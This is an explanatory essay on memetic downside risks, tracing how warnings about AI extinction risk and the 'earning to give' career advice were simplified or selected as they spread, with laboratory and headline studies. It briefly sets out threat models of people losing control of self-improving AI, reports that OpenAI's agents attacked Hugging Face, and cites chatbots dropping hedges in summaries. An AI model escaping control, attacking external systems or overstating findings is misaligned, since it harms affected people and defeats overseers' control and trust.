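# Memetic downside risks: how warnings are simplified until they discredit their cause

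## What a memetic downside risk is

A memetic downside risk is the risk that an idea does unintended harm because it changes as people repeat it. The concept applies to any idea, such as career advice or a medical claim. It matters especially to people who issue public warnings, because a careful message about a serious problem can turn into a crude one that makes their cause look unfounded or overdramatic. Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are a prominent example.

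People who warn of existential risk from AI claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. Developers train a modern AI system on large amounts of data rather than designing it part by part, so it may have aims that nobody chose or fully understands. If such systems come to act on their own, and to improve their successors faster than people can check the work, people may lose control of them for good. Most who hold this view present the outcome as a possibility that precautions can make less likely. The best-known short version of the warning is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that reads in part "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers disagree widely about how likely the outcome is, but concern extends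 well beyond campaigners. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the participating AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable systems.

### Memes, downside risks and the 2020 definition

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "meme" in 1976 for a unit of information that spreads through a society, by analogy with the gene. People copy memes, the copies differ from the original, and people repeat some versions more often than others, much as genes replicate, mutate and undergo selection. *Whatever happened to memetics?* (Fog, 2023) gives the example of a funny joke, which travels further than a bad one. A meme's "fitness" is its ability to spread, whether it benefits or harms the people who carry it, so the version that spreads best may be false or differ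 from what its author meant.

A downside risk is the possibility that an action has a bad effect even though it is good overall or someone expected or intended it to be good. The risk lowers the action's expected value (the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities) but does not necessarily make it negative.

Aird (2020) combined the two concepts in *Memetic downside risks*, a post for the research organisation Convergence Analysis. He defined memetic downside risks as "risks of unintended negative effects that arise from how ideas 'evolve' over time". "Ideas" here include true and false information, moral claims, plans and methods. Each way of stating an idea counts as a separate version.

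Aird based the post on Shovelain and Gómez Emilsson's earlier *Why Care About Meme Hazards and Thoughts on How to Handle Them*. Their term "meme hazards" was broader, covering any harm from the spread of an idea, changed or unchanged, and much of their advice concerned new and powerful discoveries. But they had already made the evolutionary point that an idea that benefits everyone can become harmful if the harmful version spreads better. They listed eight tendencies. Ideas become noisier, simpler, and easier to memorise and communicate. Ideas also set off arms races between competitors, stand out more, show off the speaker's intelligence or connections, promise more than they deliver, and become more useful.

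### How ideas change

Aird reduced the list to four directions and treated random change separately.

Ideas tend to become simpler as they spread because simple versions are easier to understand, remember and pass on. They also tend to become more salient, meaning more noticeable and memorable, because people notice and retell what strikes them, especially if it provokes strong negative emotions. Convergence Analysis illustrated salience with a partly hypothetical case from AI. A researcher sets out reasons to think carefully about existential risk. Several newspapers report it, and readers share most the articles that announce extinction within twenty years, carry a picture of the Terminator and leave out the researcher's proposals for reducing the danger. Other newspapers copy those articles, and work on AI safety loses respect.

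A similar case came in October 2026, when Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, spoke at a summit in India. According to NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026), he put the chance of extinction "or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation" at roughly one in three, called the figure an intuitive assessment, and said he was optimistic that science could solve the problem. He also asked for independent auditors, mandatory incident reports and licences for the largest training runs. RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) reported a one-in-three chance that AI will kill humanity within ten years. It left out the possibility of derailment without extinction, the remark about intuition and all of Turner's remedies, and added references to *The Matrix* and *The Terminator*. Neither outlet gives readership figures, so it is unclear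 which version spread further.

The third direction is toward usefulness, since people have good reason to repeat ideas that work. Aird expected this to be beneficial in the vast majority of cases, except where greater ability is dangerous. For example, research methods have spread and improved for centuries, with great benefits, but this has arguably also raised the risk of catastrophe from new technologies. An idea can also be useful only to the speaker. If people adopt political beliefs partly to show loyalty to a group, more extreme versions may prevail because they show more loyalty.

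Perceived usefulness is different because people often cannot check whether an idea works. For example, a scientist might report that a treatment looked promising in a small exploratory trial, but the public hears that it cures cancer, which sounds more worth sharing. Money may then go to that treatment instead of better options. Stefan Schubert calls this loss of qualifications "hedge drift". Aird expected the tendency to be weaker where people can easily test an idea's value.

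Ideas can change at random, without anyone preferring one version to another. In the game of telephone, players whisper a sentence along a line and each one mishears it a little. Chance also partly determines which of several versions survives, as it does with genes in a small population; Aird called this "memetic drift". He expected random changes to do harm more often than good, since there are more ways to garble an idea than to improve it, but thought the harm would typically be small.

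### Earning to give

Aird's main example comes from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good. It is part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways of helping others. In its early years 80,000 Hours popularised "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. On Aird's account, the organisation offered this as one strategy among many, suitable for a minority, but people simplified it in the retelling. The press preferred the simplified versions because they caught attention, readers remembered them, and some potential supporters turned away.

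The record from 2013 supports only part of this story. In February of that year William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, wrote an article on the subject for the online magazine Quartz. He qualified the claim when he announced the article in Practical Ethics' *Wall St, Charity, and Saving the World* (2013), writing that "often, one can do more good" by funding charities than by working for them. The article, *To save the world, don't get a job at a charity* (MacAskill, 2013), was blunter. The rest of its title was "go work on Wall Street", and in it MacAskill said he had concluded that earning and donating was "in fact better". He did not mention research or politics as alternatives. A radio programme's summary, The Takeaway's *Want to Give Back?* (2013), gave the advice as "Get a job on Wall Street", which is little simpler than MacAskill's own title.

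Later that year, the Washington Post published *Join Wall Street. Save the World*, Matthews's profile of Jason Trigg, a young man who had gone into finance in order to donate. Matthews told readers that MacAskill and his colleague Toby Ord did not think earning to give was the best choice for all or even most people. In this case, the caveat was lost in what others wrote about the article. A summary on a University of Notre Dame ethics site describes effective altruists as people whose "life's goal" is to donate all they can to the best charities. Mic's reply, *You Don't Need to Join Wall Street to "Save The World"*, set out to challenge the "implicit assumption" that giving the most money is the best route, although Matthews had expressly said that the two philosophers did not hold this view for most people.

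At a conference in August 2014, 80,000 Hours staff found that many effective altruists, "supposedly the people who know us best", still saw them mainly as advocates of earning to give. The organisation's *Our mistakes* says that, as a result, "we've put off people who would have been interested in us otherwise." The organisation gives no count of those people and no evidence beyond its own impression.

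MacAskill published a correction in July 2015. He had asked four members of the team what share of altruistic graduates from good universities, open to any career, should earn to give in the long term, and their answers ranged from 10 to 20 per cent. 80,000 Hours (2015) also explained why the misconception persisted. Earning to give was simpler and more memorable than its other advice, and controversial enough to appeal to the media. Those reasons fit Aird's account well, but the others complicate it. 80,000 Hours had led with the idea "as a marketing strategy", and had once believed that at least a large proportion of people should follow it. That admission is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Our mistakes* that it had "always believed" the advice suited a minority. Part of the public's misconception in 2015 was an accurate description of what 80,000 Hours had once believed. Not everyone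 in the movement accepted the corrected figure either. Hurford, in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people*, suggested a share closer to 50 per cent, if not as high as 80.

The correction was then simplified in turn. Practical Ethics' *If you want to do the most good* retold it as an admission that the push for earning to give had been "a marketing strategy". MacAskill added a clarification to his own post, saying that he had used the idea as an illustration and had not pushed back when journalists dwelt on it, but had never pretended that it was all 80,000 Hours cared about. 80,000 Hours later judged that MacAskill's post had "created a much stronger meme than we intended". *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research that might help with job*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that a person who reads about effective altruism once a year may need to hear that it "is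 not all about earning to give", while a close follower who hears this many times may conclude that earning to give is a poor choice. When 80,000 Hours found around 2020 that its readers overestimated its focus on AI, it decided against a similarly blunt correction.

The example is therefore better evidence of selection than of alteration. MacAskill put out a hedged version and a blunt one at about the same time, and others repeated the blunt one. (Quartz presumably also had more readers than a philosophy blog, which could explain some of that.)

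### Neighbouring concepts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The standard example is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, which is dangerous without any change if one accurate copy reaches the wrong person. A memetic downside risk arises only when an idea changes, and the idea need not be true. Convergence Analysis gives alternative medicine as an example of a memetic downside risk that is not an information hazard, because its simple and impressive claims may crowd out those of mainstream medicine, and people are harmed by believing false claims. The two categories overlap when true information becomes dangerous as people refine it, as may have happened with some research methods.

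Plain misinformation differs from a memetic downside risk because it doesn't begin with a sound message. Fog describes a friend who posted on Facebook that experts had found the Covid-19 virus to be man-made. When Fog asked who the experts were, the friend replied that he was the expert and had made it up. His post had no careful message behind it to discredit. A hostile restatement of a careful message still falls under the concept, because the first speaker did not intend the harm.

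Ordinary bad publicity can damage a cause just as much without any distortion. 80,000 Hours had presented Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a model of earning to give. FTX collapsed in November 2022 and prosecutors indicted him. Accurate reports of these events embarrassed the organisation, and wording its advice more carefully would not have prevented that.

### Three hard cases

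Some messages are blunt from the start. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote online that AI's own builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post, which had drawn 24.1 million views. If people read those words and think less of AI safety, the message has not mutated, and Coxon ran an ordinary downside risk. But many others who warn about AI had published warnings with varying degrees of caution, and this is the one the public spread. Aird counts each wording as a version and selection as part of the process, so the wider group faces a memetic downside risk even if nobody alters a word. Coxon would also dispute that his version is the distorted one. He wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express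 fear in private, which, if he is right, makes their careful public statements the altered copies.

A restatement can sound extreme and still be accurate. A headline that says experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI repeats the 2023 statement faithfully, because the statement is about extinction and was kept short so that people could voice severe concerns more easily. A reader who finds the headline absurd would find the original absurd too. That may be a real downside of speaking, but it is not a memetic one. The distinction is harder to draw in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). The text under that headline gives the view of Paul Christiano, a long-standing AI safety researcher, who sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Permanent loss of control counts as an existential catastrophe, but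 people could survive it, so someone who reads only the headline takes away a related but more dramatic claim.

Distortion can also help a cause. After the Washington Post article, 80,000 Hours complained that people wrongly thought it recommended earning to give as typically the best career. In the same post, it reported a surge of over 10,000 visitors to its website in two weeks, which it attributed to the article and a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer. In 2015, MacAskill still thought that far too few altruistic people outside the movement considered earning to give, so the crude version may even have moved the general public in the direction he wanted. A distortion is a downside risk only if it does some harm, but it can do harm and still benefit the cause on balance.

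### Objections to the theory behind it

Aird called many of his claims "somewhat speculative". He asked for evidence on how likely ideas are to change in each direction, how often such changes do harm, and which countermeasures work. He also saw some merit in the common criticisms that the insights of memetics, the study of memes, are mostly common sense and that its claims lack empirical support.

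Memetics was short-lived as a science, and its journal closed in 2005. Fog, who is sympathetic to the field, thinks its researchers took the analogy with genes too far. They argued at length over what the basic unit of culture is and whether it can be divided, and they built mathematical models without finding real data to fit them. Scholars in the humanities also disliked seeing biology applied to culture. Fog proposes treating the meme as a fuzzy concept and asking what features of a message make people repeat it.

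The claim that salient versions spread is empty if the only sign of salience is that a version spread. Fog's example of a hit song shows the same problem. One researcher explains the hit by saying that people like the melody, another by saying that the tune is catchy, and Fog accepts that the two are in effect saying the same thing. The claim about salience becomes testable once someone measures simplicity or emotional force before counting how often each version is shared.

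The most ambitious form of memetics holds that memes are replicators that evolve for their own benefit. *Gene and Meme*, an essay on the website of the psychologist Susan Blackmore, contrasts this view with rival theories of cultural evolution, which deny that cultural items are replicators at all. A concern about distorted warnings assumes only that people change what they repeat and prefer to repeat some things over others.

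### The argument about public warnings

A commenter on Aird's post describes how a simplified version of an idea can damage the original. The commenter had criticised the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs for ignoring people who pursue higher needs while lower ones go unmet, but then read Maslow's paper and found that it acknowledged such people and called the theory somewhat speculative. The popular version had left out both points, and Maslow had been blamed for its omissions.

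Something similar happens to warnings, on a scale that matters, only if five separate claims are all true. For example, a crude version of a warning doesn't reduce a cause's credibility if people still believe it, and a ridiculous headline doesn't do much damage if readers forget it within a week.

1. Others will restate a public warning in forms that its authors do not control.
2. Simpler and more dramatic forms spread better than careful ones.
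3. People judge the cause by the form that reaches them.
4. That form is less credible than the original.
5. The lowered judgement lasts and costs the cause support.

Communicators should therefore weigh this risk before they speak. They may still decide to speak, even bluntly, if the warning would do enough good.

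## How a message changes as it is passed on

A careful warning can become crude through alteration or selection, even if nobody wants to distort it. Alteration happens when each person who retells the warning drops or changes a little of it, so the tenth version may differ greatly from the first. Selection happens when several versions circulate and people repeat some more often than others. This can change what most people hear without anyone altering a word, as happened when the public picked up the blunter of MacAskill's two statements about earning to give.

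Researchers detect alteration by comparing each retelling with the one before it, and selection by comparing how often people choose or repeat competing versions of the same message.

### Hedge drift

One form of alteration is hedge drift, Schubert's term for the loss of qualifications as a claim spreads. The invented example below follows one claim about wine through four retellings. The first four wordings come from a scale for grading how strongly a text claims that one thing causes another, used in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014).

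1. A research paper: drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates.
2. The university's press release: drinking wine might increase cancer risk.
3. A newspaper article: drinking wine can increase cancer risk.
4. A headline on another site: drinking wine increases cancer risk.
5. A reader, to a friend: wine gives you cancer.

The paper reports only that the two things occur together, which could be because wine drinkers also smoke more. The press release suggests that wine may be a cause. The newspaper drops that doubt, the headline drops the suggestion that the effect depends on circumstances, and the reader no longer mentions risk. Each step is small enough for an honest person to take without noticing, but the reader's claim is very different from the paper's.

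Schubert compared hedge drift to the "motte and bailey", a debating tactic in which one person makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and then returns to the bold one. In hedge drift, the original speaker makes only the modest claim and other people make the bold one. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his point that some speakers may want this, because others then spread the bold claim while they have to defend only the modest one. Schubert also thought that speakers who don't want this should still expect it, and that they have some duty to prevent it if they easily can.

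### Retelling in the laboratory

Psychologists use diffusion chains, which resemble the game of telephone, to study how messages change. Frederic Bartlett pioneered the method more than 80 years ago and found that British participants gradually changed a Native American story to fit their own culture.

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, applied the method to triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. They ran 15 chains and analysed up to ten people in each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with differing views of triclosan, then discussed it with a second person for as long as they liked. The second person discussed it with a third, and so on.

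The researchers identified 61 units of information in the conversations and tracked each one down the chains. In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 units. Thirteen of them reached the second position and three reached the last, all distorted. Later speakers added seven new units, two of which survived. Across the 15 chains, the heaviest losses came at the first two positions, after which each unit had about a 20 per cent chance of disappearing at each step. The chains also diverged. One came to focus on breastfeeding, another on environmental damage and a third on Greenpeace protests.

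Speakers dropped reassuring statements faster than alarming ones. On the curves the researchers fitted to their data, the tenth speaker made about 24 per cent as many negative statements about triclosan as the first, but only about 11 per cent as many positive ones. As the message became shorter, a larger share of it was alarming.

This was an average, and some people made the message more reassuring. Those who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to favour the negative statements, although the correlation was weak (0.25), and the researchers measured these opinions after the conversations, when the message had already had a chance to influence them. Listeners in turn moved towards what they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues describe this with a simple formula:

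new view = old view + *s* × (message − old view)

Here a listener's view runs from 0 (not dangerous at all) to 1 (extremely dangerous). A message's value is the share of negative statements among its positive and negative ones. The listener's openness to influence, *s*, was about 0.45 in the experiment. For example, someone who starts at 0.4 and hears a message that is 80 per cent negative moves to 0.58.

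The researchers then simulated longer chains in which speakers also shifted the message towards their own view. Over many retellings, an even-handed message became strongly alarming among people who were initially worried and strongly reassuring among people who were not. A neutral message in a neutral group could end at either extreme by chance. So retelling may make a warning milder among people who already think the danger is minor.

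Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, asked whether the type of danger affects how a message changes. Psychologists use the term "dread risk" for dangers that people see as uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary and catastrophic, such as nuclear accidents. The study had 154 participants in 14 chains, seven on nuclear energy and seven on food additives, which people dread less. The first person in each chain read four documents with 21 positive and 21 negative statements in total, then wrote a message for the next person.

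Across the nuclear chains, 74 per cent of the positive and negative statements were negative, compared with 65 per cent in the food-additive chains. The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food-additive chains. Jagiello and Hills concluded that messages about dreaded topics become negative faster. But when they directly tested whether position in the chain mattered more for one topic than for the other, they found no significant difference, so the evidence for their conclusion is weaker than it looks.

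They also tested whether going back to the original documents would correct the message. At the sixth position each chain split into two branches, and in one of them the sixth person read the original documents as well as the fifth person's message. These people distorted 20 per cent of statements, compared with 61 per cent for those who read only the message. However, in the nuclear chains their messages were still much more negative than the first person's, and not significantly less negative than those in the other branch.

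Both experiments support the premise that the people who issue a warning do not control how others restate it. They show less about what happens to hedges, because "may cause cancer" and "causes cancer" both count as negative statements. Neither provides evidence that people found the altered messages ridiculous. In Jagiello and Hills's study, participants' worry rose by an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale.

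### Exaggeration in press releases

Some of the exaggeration in health news starts before journalists write their stories, although they often get the blame. Sumner and colleagues collected 462 press releases on health-related research issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper by giving readers more direct advice, turning a correlation into a cause, or applying a result from animals or cells to humans.

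| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the press release had it | News stories with it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Correlation presented as cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell results applied to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

These figures don't prove that journalists copied the exaggeration, since the same finding may tempt both press officers and journalists to overstate it. But the differences are large, and journalists rely heavily on press releases. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, note that scientists approve their universities' releases. When a release drops the first hedges, then, the scientists can still correct it. They have more control, at least over the first retelling, than the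 premise about uncontrolled restatement suggests.

Press offices may be able to overstate less. The title of Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, indicates that overstated causal claims became less common in press releases after researchers studied the problem. Other changes over the same years could also explain the improvement.

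### Summaries by language models

Many people now learn about research from chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot's summary is another retelling, and it can leave out hedges in the original research.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion. It can replace a statement about a particular group with one about a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective". It can put a past result into the present tense, which suggests the result holds beyond the people studied. Or it can turn a finding into a recommendation.

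Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such broad conclusion. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o for a simple summary of each, 65 of its summaries contained one. The number rose to 80 when they told it to avoid inaccuracies. The same instruction raised the number for the Chinese model DeepSeek from 46 to 87, but lowered it for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 31 to 24. None of the three Claude models in the study produced summaries that differed significantly from the original abstracts in how often they contained broad conclusions.

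The researchers also compared machine summaries of full medical articles with human experts' summaries of the same articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the machine summaries.

Some of these changes are harmless. Few readers will be misled if "the drug reduced pain" becomes "the drug reduces pain", and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, and developers have since replaced them, so the exact rates are out of date. The study also covered summaries of research rather than public warnings, and only one retelling at a time. Still, it shows that a model can drop qualifications even when nobody intends to alarm readers, and that asking for accuracy may not help.

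### Which versions people choose

A diffusion chain can't show whether dramatic messages spread further than careful ones, because each person passes the message to exactly one listener. To test this, researchers have to let different versions compete for attention.

If drama attracts journalists, exaggerated press releases should get more coverage. Sumner and colleagues found that, for each of the three kinds of exaggeration, exaggerated releases were about seven percentage points more likely to lead to at least one news story, but differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out a moderate advantage. Caveats did not seem to put journalists off. Of the releases that qualified their causal claims, 69 per cent received coverage, compared with 51 per cent of those that did not, although few releases contained such caveats.

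Better evidence comes from Upworthy, a website known for headlines designed to attract clicks. Between 2013 and 2015, it showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story and recorded which ones they clicked. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. Each experiment used a single story, so the study could separate the effect of the wording from that of the subject.

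For a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and each positive word lowered it by about 1 per cent. These are relative changes. On average, 1.39 per cent of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one more negative word would raise that to about 1.42 per cent.

The results for particular emotions give less support to the idea that frightening messages spread best. Words associated with sadness increased clicks, words associated with fear reduced them, and those associated with anger had no clear effect. The evidence on simplicity is also mixed, since people preferred simpler wording but longer headlines.

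Unlike clicking, however, sharing is public and affects a person's reputation. Robertson and colleagues cite earlier studies that linked fear and anger to sharing and found larger effects than their own study did. The title of another paper, *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, states a similar result. But *Linguistic effects on news headline success* cites research in which people on Twitter expressed positive feelings more often than negative ones. The premise that simpler and more dramatic forms spread better therefore has some support, but the advantage seems to depend on the emotion and on whether people are reading or sharing.

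### Availability cascades

A claim's small advantage can grow if repetition makes the claim more convincing. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this process an "availability cascade" in 1999. The name refers to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

Suppose a local newspaper reports that a chemical has leaked into a town's water. Residents talk about it, so the danger comes to mind more easily and seems more likely. People who know little about chemicals take their neighbours' concern as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Public concern leads to more news coverage, and the process repeats.

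This process can occur whether or not the chemical is dangerous. A cascade can spread a baseless scare, but it can also draw attention to a real hazard that officials have ignored for years. Kuran and Sunstein recognised that campaigners who try to start cascades may do good as well as harm. A warning's sudden popularity is therefore equally poor evidence for and against it. The same process can spread the belief that a warning is silly, if people keep hearing others laugh at it and stay silent to avoid looking foolish.

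### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how quickly alteration and selection could change a message. The numbers are illustrative.

Suppose a researcher warns that AI could cause a catastrophe "if nothing is done", and each person who retells the warning keeps that caveat with probability 0.8. The chance that it survives *n* retellings is 0.8ⁿ, which is about 33 per cent for five retellings. If the warning has three such caveats and people drop them independently, the chance that all three survive five retellings is about 3.5 per cent.

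The figure of 0.8 matches the later steps in the triclosan chains, where about a fifth of the information disappeared at each step. Jagiello and Hills found that their written messages lost 35 to 37 per cent per step. At that rate, a caveat would survive five retellings only about one time in ten.

For selection, suppose that a dramatic version makes up 5 per cent of all mentions and a careful version the other 95 per cent, and that people repeat the dramatic one 1.5 times as often in each round. The ratio of dramatic to careful mentions starts at 5 to 95 and grows by a factor of 1.5 per round:

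ratio after *n* rounds = (5/95) × 1.5ⁿ

Although nobody changes the wording of either version, the dramatic one overtakes the careful one in the eighth round and accounts for about 75 per cent of mentions after ten rounds.

The result depends heavily on the assumed factor of 1.5. At Upworthy, one negative word raised clicks by 2.3 per cent. If the dramatic version had only that advantage in each round, its share would rise from 5 to about 6 per cent after ten rounds. The 2.3 per cent figure isn't an estimate of the true advantage either, because it measures clicks rather than repetition.

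The model also leaves out several things that could protect the careful version:

- **Correction.** If critics turned a tenth of the dramatic mentions back into careful ones after each round, the dramatic share would never rise above 70 per cent. If they corrected a third, it would not grow at all.
- **Return to the source.** The caveat disappears quickly because each person hears only the previous retelling. If everyone read the original before repeating it, each would keep the caveat with probability 0.8, however many people had repeated it before.
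- **Audiences that reward accuracy.** Specialists may repeat the careful version more often because a crude one would embarrass them. The dramatic version would then lose ground among them, even while it spread among the general public.

The calculation treats alteration and selection separately, but in practice they can reinforce each other. People who drop caveats produce new dramatic versions, which others may prefer to repeat.

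### From food additives to AI

None of these studies used a warning about AI, but some of their findings probably apply to one. People forget details and shorten what they retell whatever the subject, and Moussaïd and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people lost or distorted different kinds of information. There is little reason to expect people to keep a condition such as "if nothing is done" more often when they retell a warning about AI than when they retell one about triclosan.

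The direction of the change is harder to predict. Human extinction fits the description of a dread risk, so nuclear energy is probably a closer comparison than food additives. But the nuclear chains started from documents about Chernobyl and Fukushima, accidents with measurable effects, and AI has caused no comparable disaster. If speakers change a message to fit what they already believe, those who fear AI will make a warning more alarming, while those who find the idea far-fetched may make it milder or stranger. The laboratory messages also started out balanced, whereas a warning about extinction is already alarming. It has less room to become more negative, so retellers are more likely to change it by dropping its conditions and proposed remedies.

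Warnings about extinction may also attract fewer readers, because they tend to use words that express fear, and such words reduced clicks in the Upworthy headline experiments. Readers might respond differently to a subject that is new to them, or share such a headline more than they click on it, but the experiments can't show whether either is true.

People can also add conclusions to claims about AI that the original claims did not include. The post *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* quotes the policy writer Dean W. Ball, who objected to a short public statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He feared that the statement would create a false appearance of agreement on giving global institutions sole control of the technology. The experiments on retelling did not measure how often people add a policy to a warning. The post's author, who is worried about AI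 and wants people to guard against such drift, admits to often being careless when arguing about AI online.

Alteration may matter less for AI warnings on social media than it did in the laboratory, because people can repost a statement word for word. Coxon's resignation message, for example, spread widely in his own words. When people copy messages exactly, only their choice of which messages to repeat can change what the public hears. None of these studies measured whether people repeat dramatic warnings about AI more often than careful ones.

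## How opponents restate a warning: labels, weak versions and the word "hoax"

The people in the laboratory chains gained nothing by dropping a hedge, but some people do gain when a warning looks foolish, such as companies that would face new rules or politicians who have promised growth. They can restate the warning themselves, or pick out the crudest version already in circulation, without waiting for it to drift.

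### Straw men and weak men

A straw man is a view that a critic invents and attributes to an opponent because it is easy to refute. In 2006 the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin pointed out that a critic can get much the same result with a weak man, which is the weakest argument that someone on the other side has actually made. The critic refutes it and then acts as if he had refuted all the other side's arguments.

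Suppose an engineer says that an old dam has a one-in-ten chance of failing within ten years unless the council repairs it. A frightened resident then tells the local paper that the dam is going to drown everyone. A councillor who dislikes the cost could attack a straw man by claiming that the engineer predicts a flood next week, or a weak man by reading out the resident's words and laughing at them.

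The engineer can quickly answer the straw man by saying that she never said it and asking the councillor for a quotation. That reply doesn't work against the weak man, because the councillor can quote the resident. If she defends the resident, she defends a claim she thinks is false, and if she disowns him, she loses an ally and seems to admit that her side panics easily. She can say that he doesn't speak for the others, but then she has to show what they think, and by then the audience may have stopped listening.

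The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander added in his 2014 essay *Weak Men Are Superweapons* that the damage spreads by association. Each attack on a bad member of a group makes people think a little worse of the whole group, even if the critic names only that member. Other members notice this and feel pushed to defend him, which makes him look more representative than he is.

Attacking a weak version of a warning is sometimes fair. If most of the town has heard only the resident's claim, someone ought to correct it, and the councillor does nothing wrong if he also answers the engineer. People can also disagree about whether a blunt speaker is unrepresentative. For example, a senior scientist at the company backed the bluntest sentence in the resignation that set off the AI dispute of September 2026.

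### The word "doomer"

A one-word label can serve as a weak man. The etymologist Barry Popik found very few uses of "doomer" before 2005, when members of an online forum about peak oil took it up. (Peak oil is the idea that world oil production will soon start to fall for good.) That February a member sorted other posters into optimists, moderates and doomers, and defined the doomer's view as "all over for the human race". A month later another member disputed someone's description of himself as a doomer, arguing that nobody who thought all effort futile would have written a book and hundreds of posts. By 2007 Richard Heinberg, who wrote about oil depletion, was using the word for people who saw "no hope" of preserving modern civilisation in recognisable form. He contrasted them with "techno-fixers", who expected the world to adjust.

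Some people were happy to be called doomers, but others took the word as an insult. Wiktionary's entry for *doomer* quotes the environmental writer David Holmgren, who complained in 2009 about being "labeled Malthusian or just 'doomer'". In 2018 users of the forum 4chan gave the name to a cartoon of a depressed young man with a cigarette, and many people who had never thought about oil learned the word.

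In debates about AI, "doomer" became the name of a side. Richard Hanania wrote of "AI doomerism" and "anti-doomers" when introducing an email exchange with the psychologist Steven Pinker. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), David Sacks, an influential adviser to President Trump on AI, has described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden administration officials. That description links the label to money and a political party. Reporters also use the word, with no obvious hostility, as shorthand for the camp someone belongs to.

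In the peak-oil sense, a doomer was sure of collapse and saw no remedy. Many people who now get the label think catastrophe is possible, often with a probability well below one half, and they campaign for measures to prevent it. The forum member who objected in March 2005 would have said they were not doomers. Calling them doomers implies that they are certain of catastrophe and see no remedy, but the speaker states neither claim, so there is no explicit statement to rebut.

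In Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (2026), Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation started the September dispute, rejects the word "doomer" as "kind of insane", arguing that the companies' chief executives say similar things in public. But Liron Shapira, a member of the campaign group PauseAI, hosts a programme called *Doom Debates* and uses "doomer" in his own titles.

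A shared label has disadvantages even for people who like it. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The attacker had joined PauseAI's online chat and written about 30 messages there. Shapira devoted an emergency episode, *Are AI Doomers "Calling for Violence" Against AI CEOs*, to answering the accusation that people like him had encouraged the attack. He said other members had told the man plainly that they did not use violence. This is the association Alexander described, in which one man's act counts against everyone who shares the label.

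### Coxon's thread and Hubinger's reply

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Pacific time, Coxon published seven posts on X. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a language model) for three years, all but the last few months at OpenAI. In the first post, which the blogger paddo reproduces in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

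Most of Coxon's argument was in the other posts, all of which appear in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He expected AI systems that could soon hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power and resources. In the sentence people remember, he said that those who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He also explained why they build it anyway. He thought many at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt they had to build these systems first because nobody else would act responsibly.

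He called this a gamble that no private company should start. In the sixth post he said he was optimistic about coordination. He thought warning shots, such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on pace. He added that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". In the last post he urged researchers at the companies to use the moment to demand different conditions.

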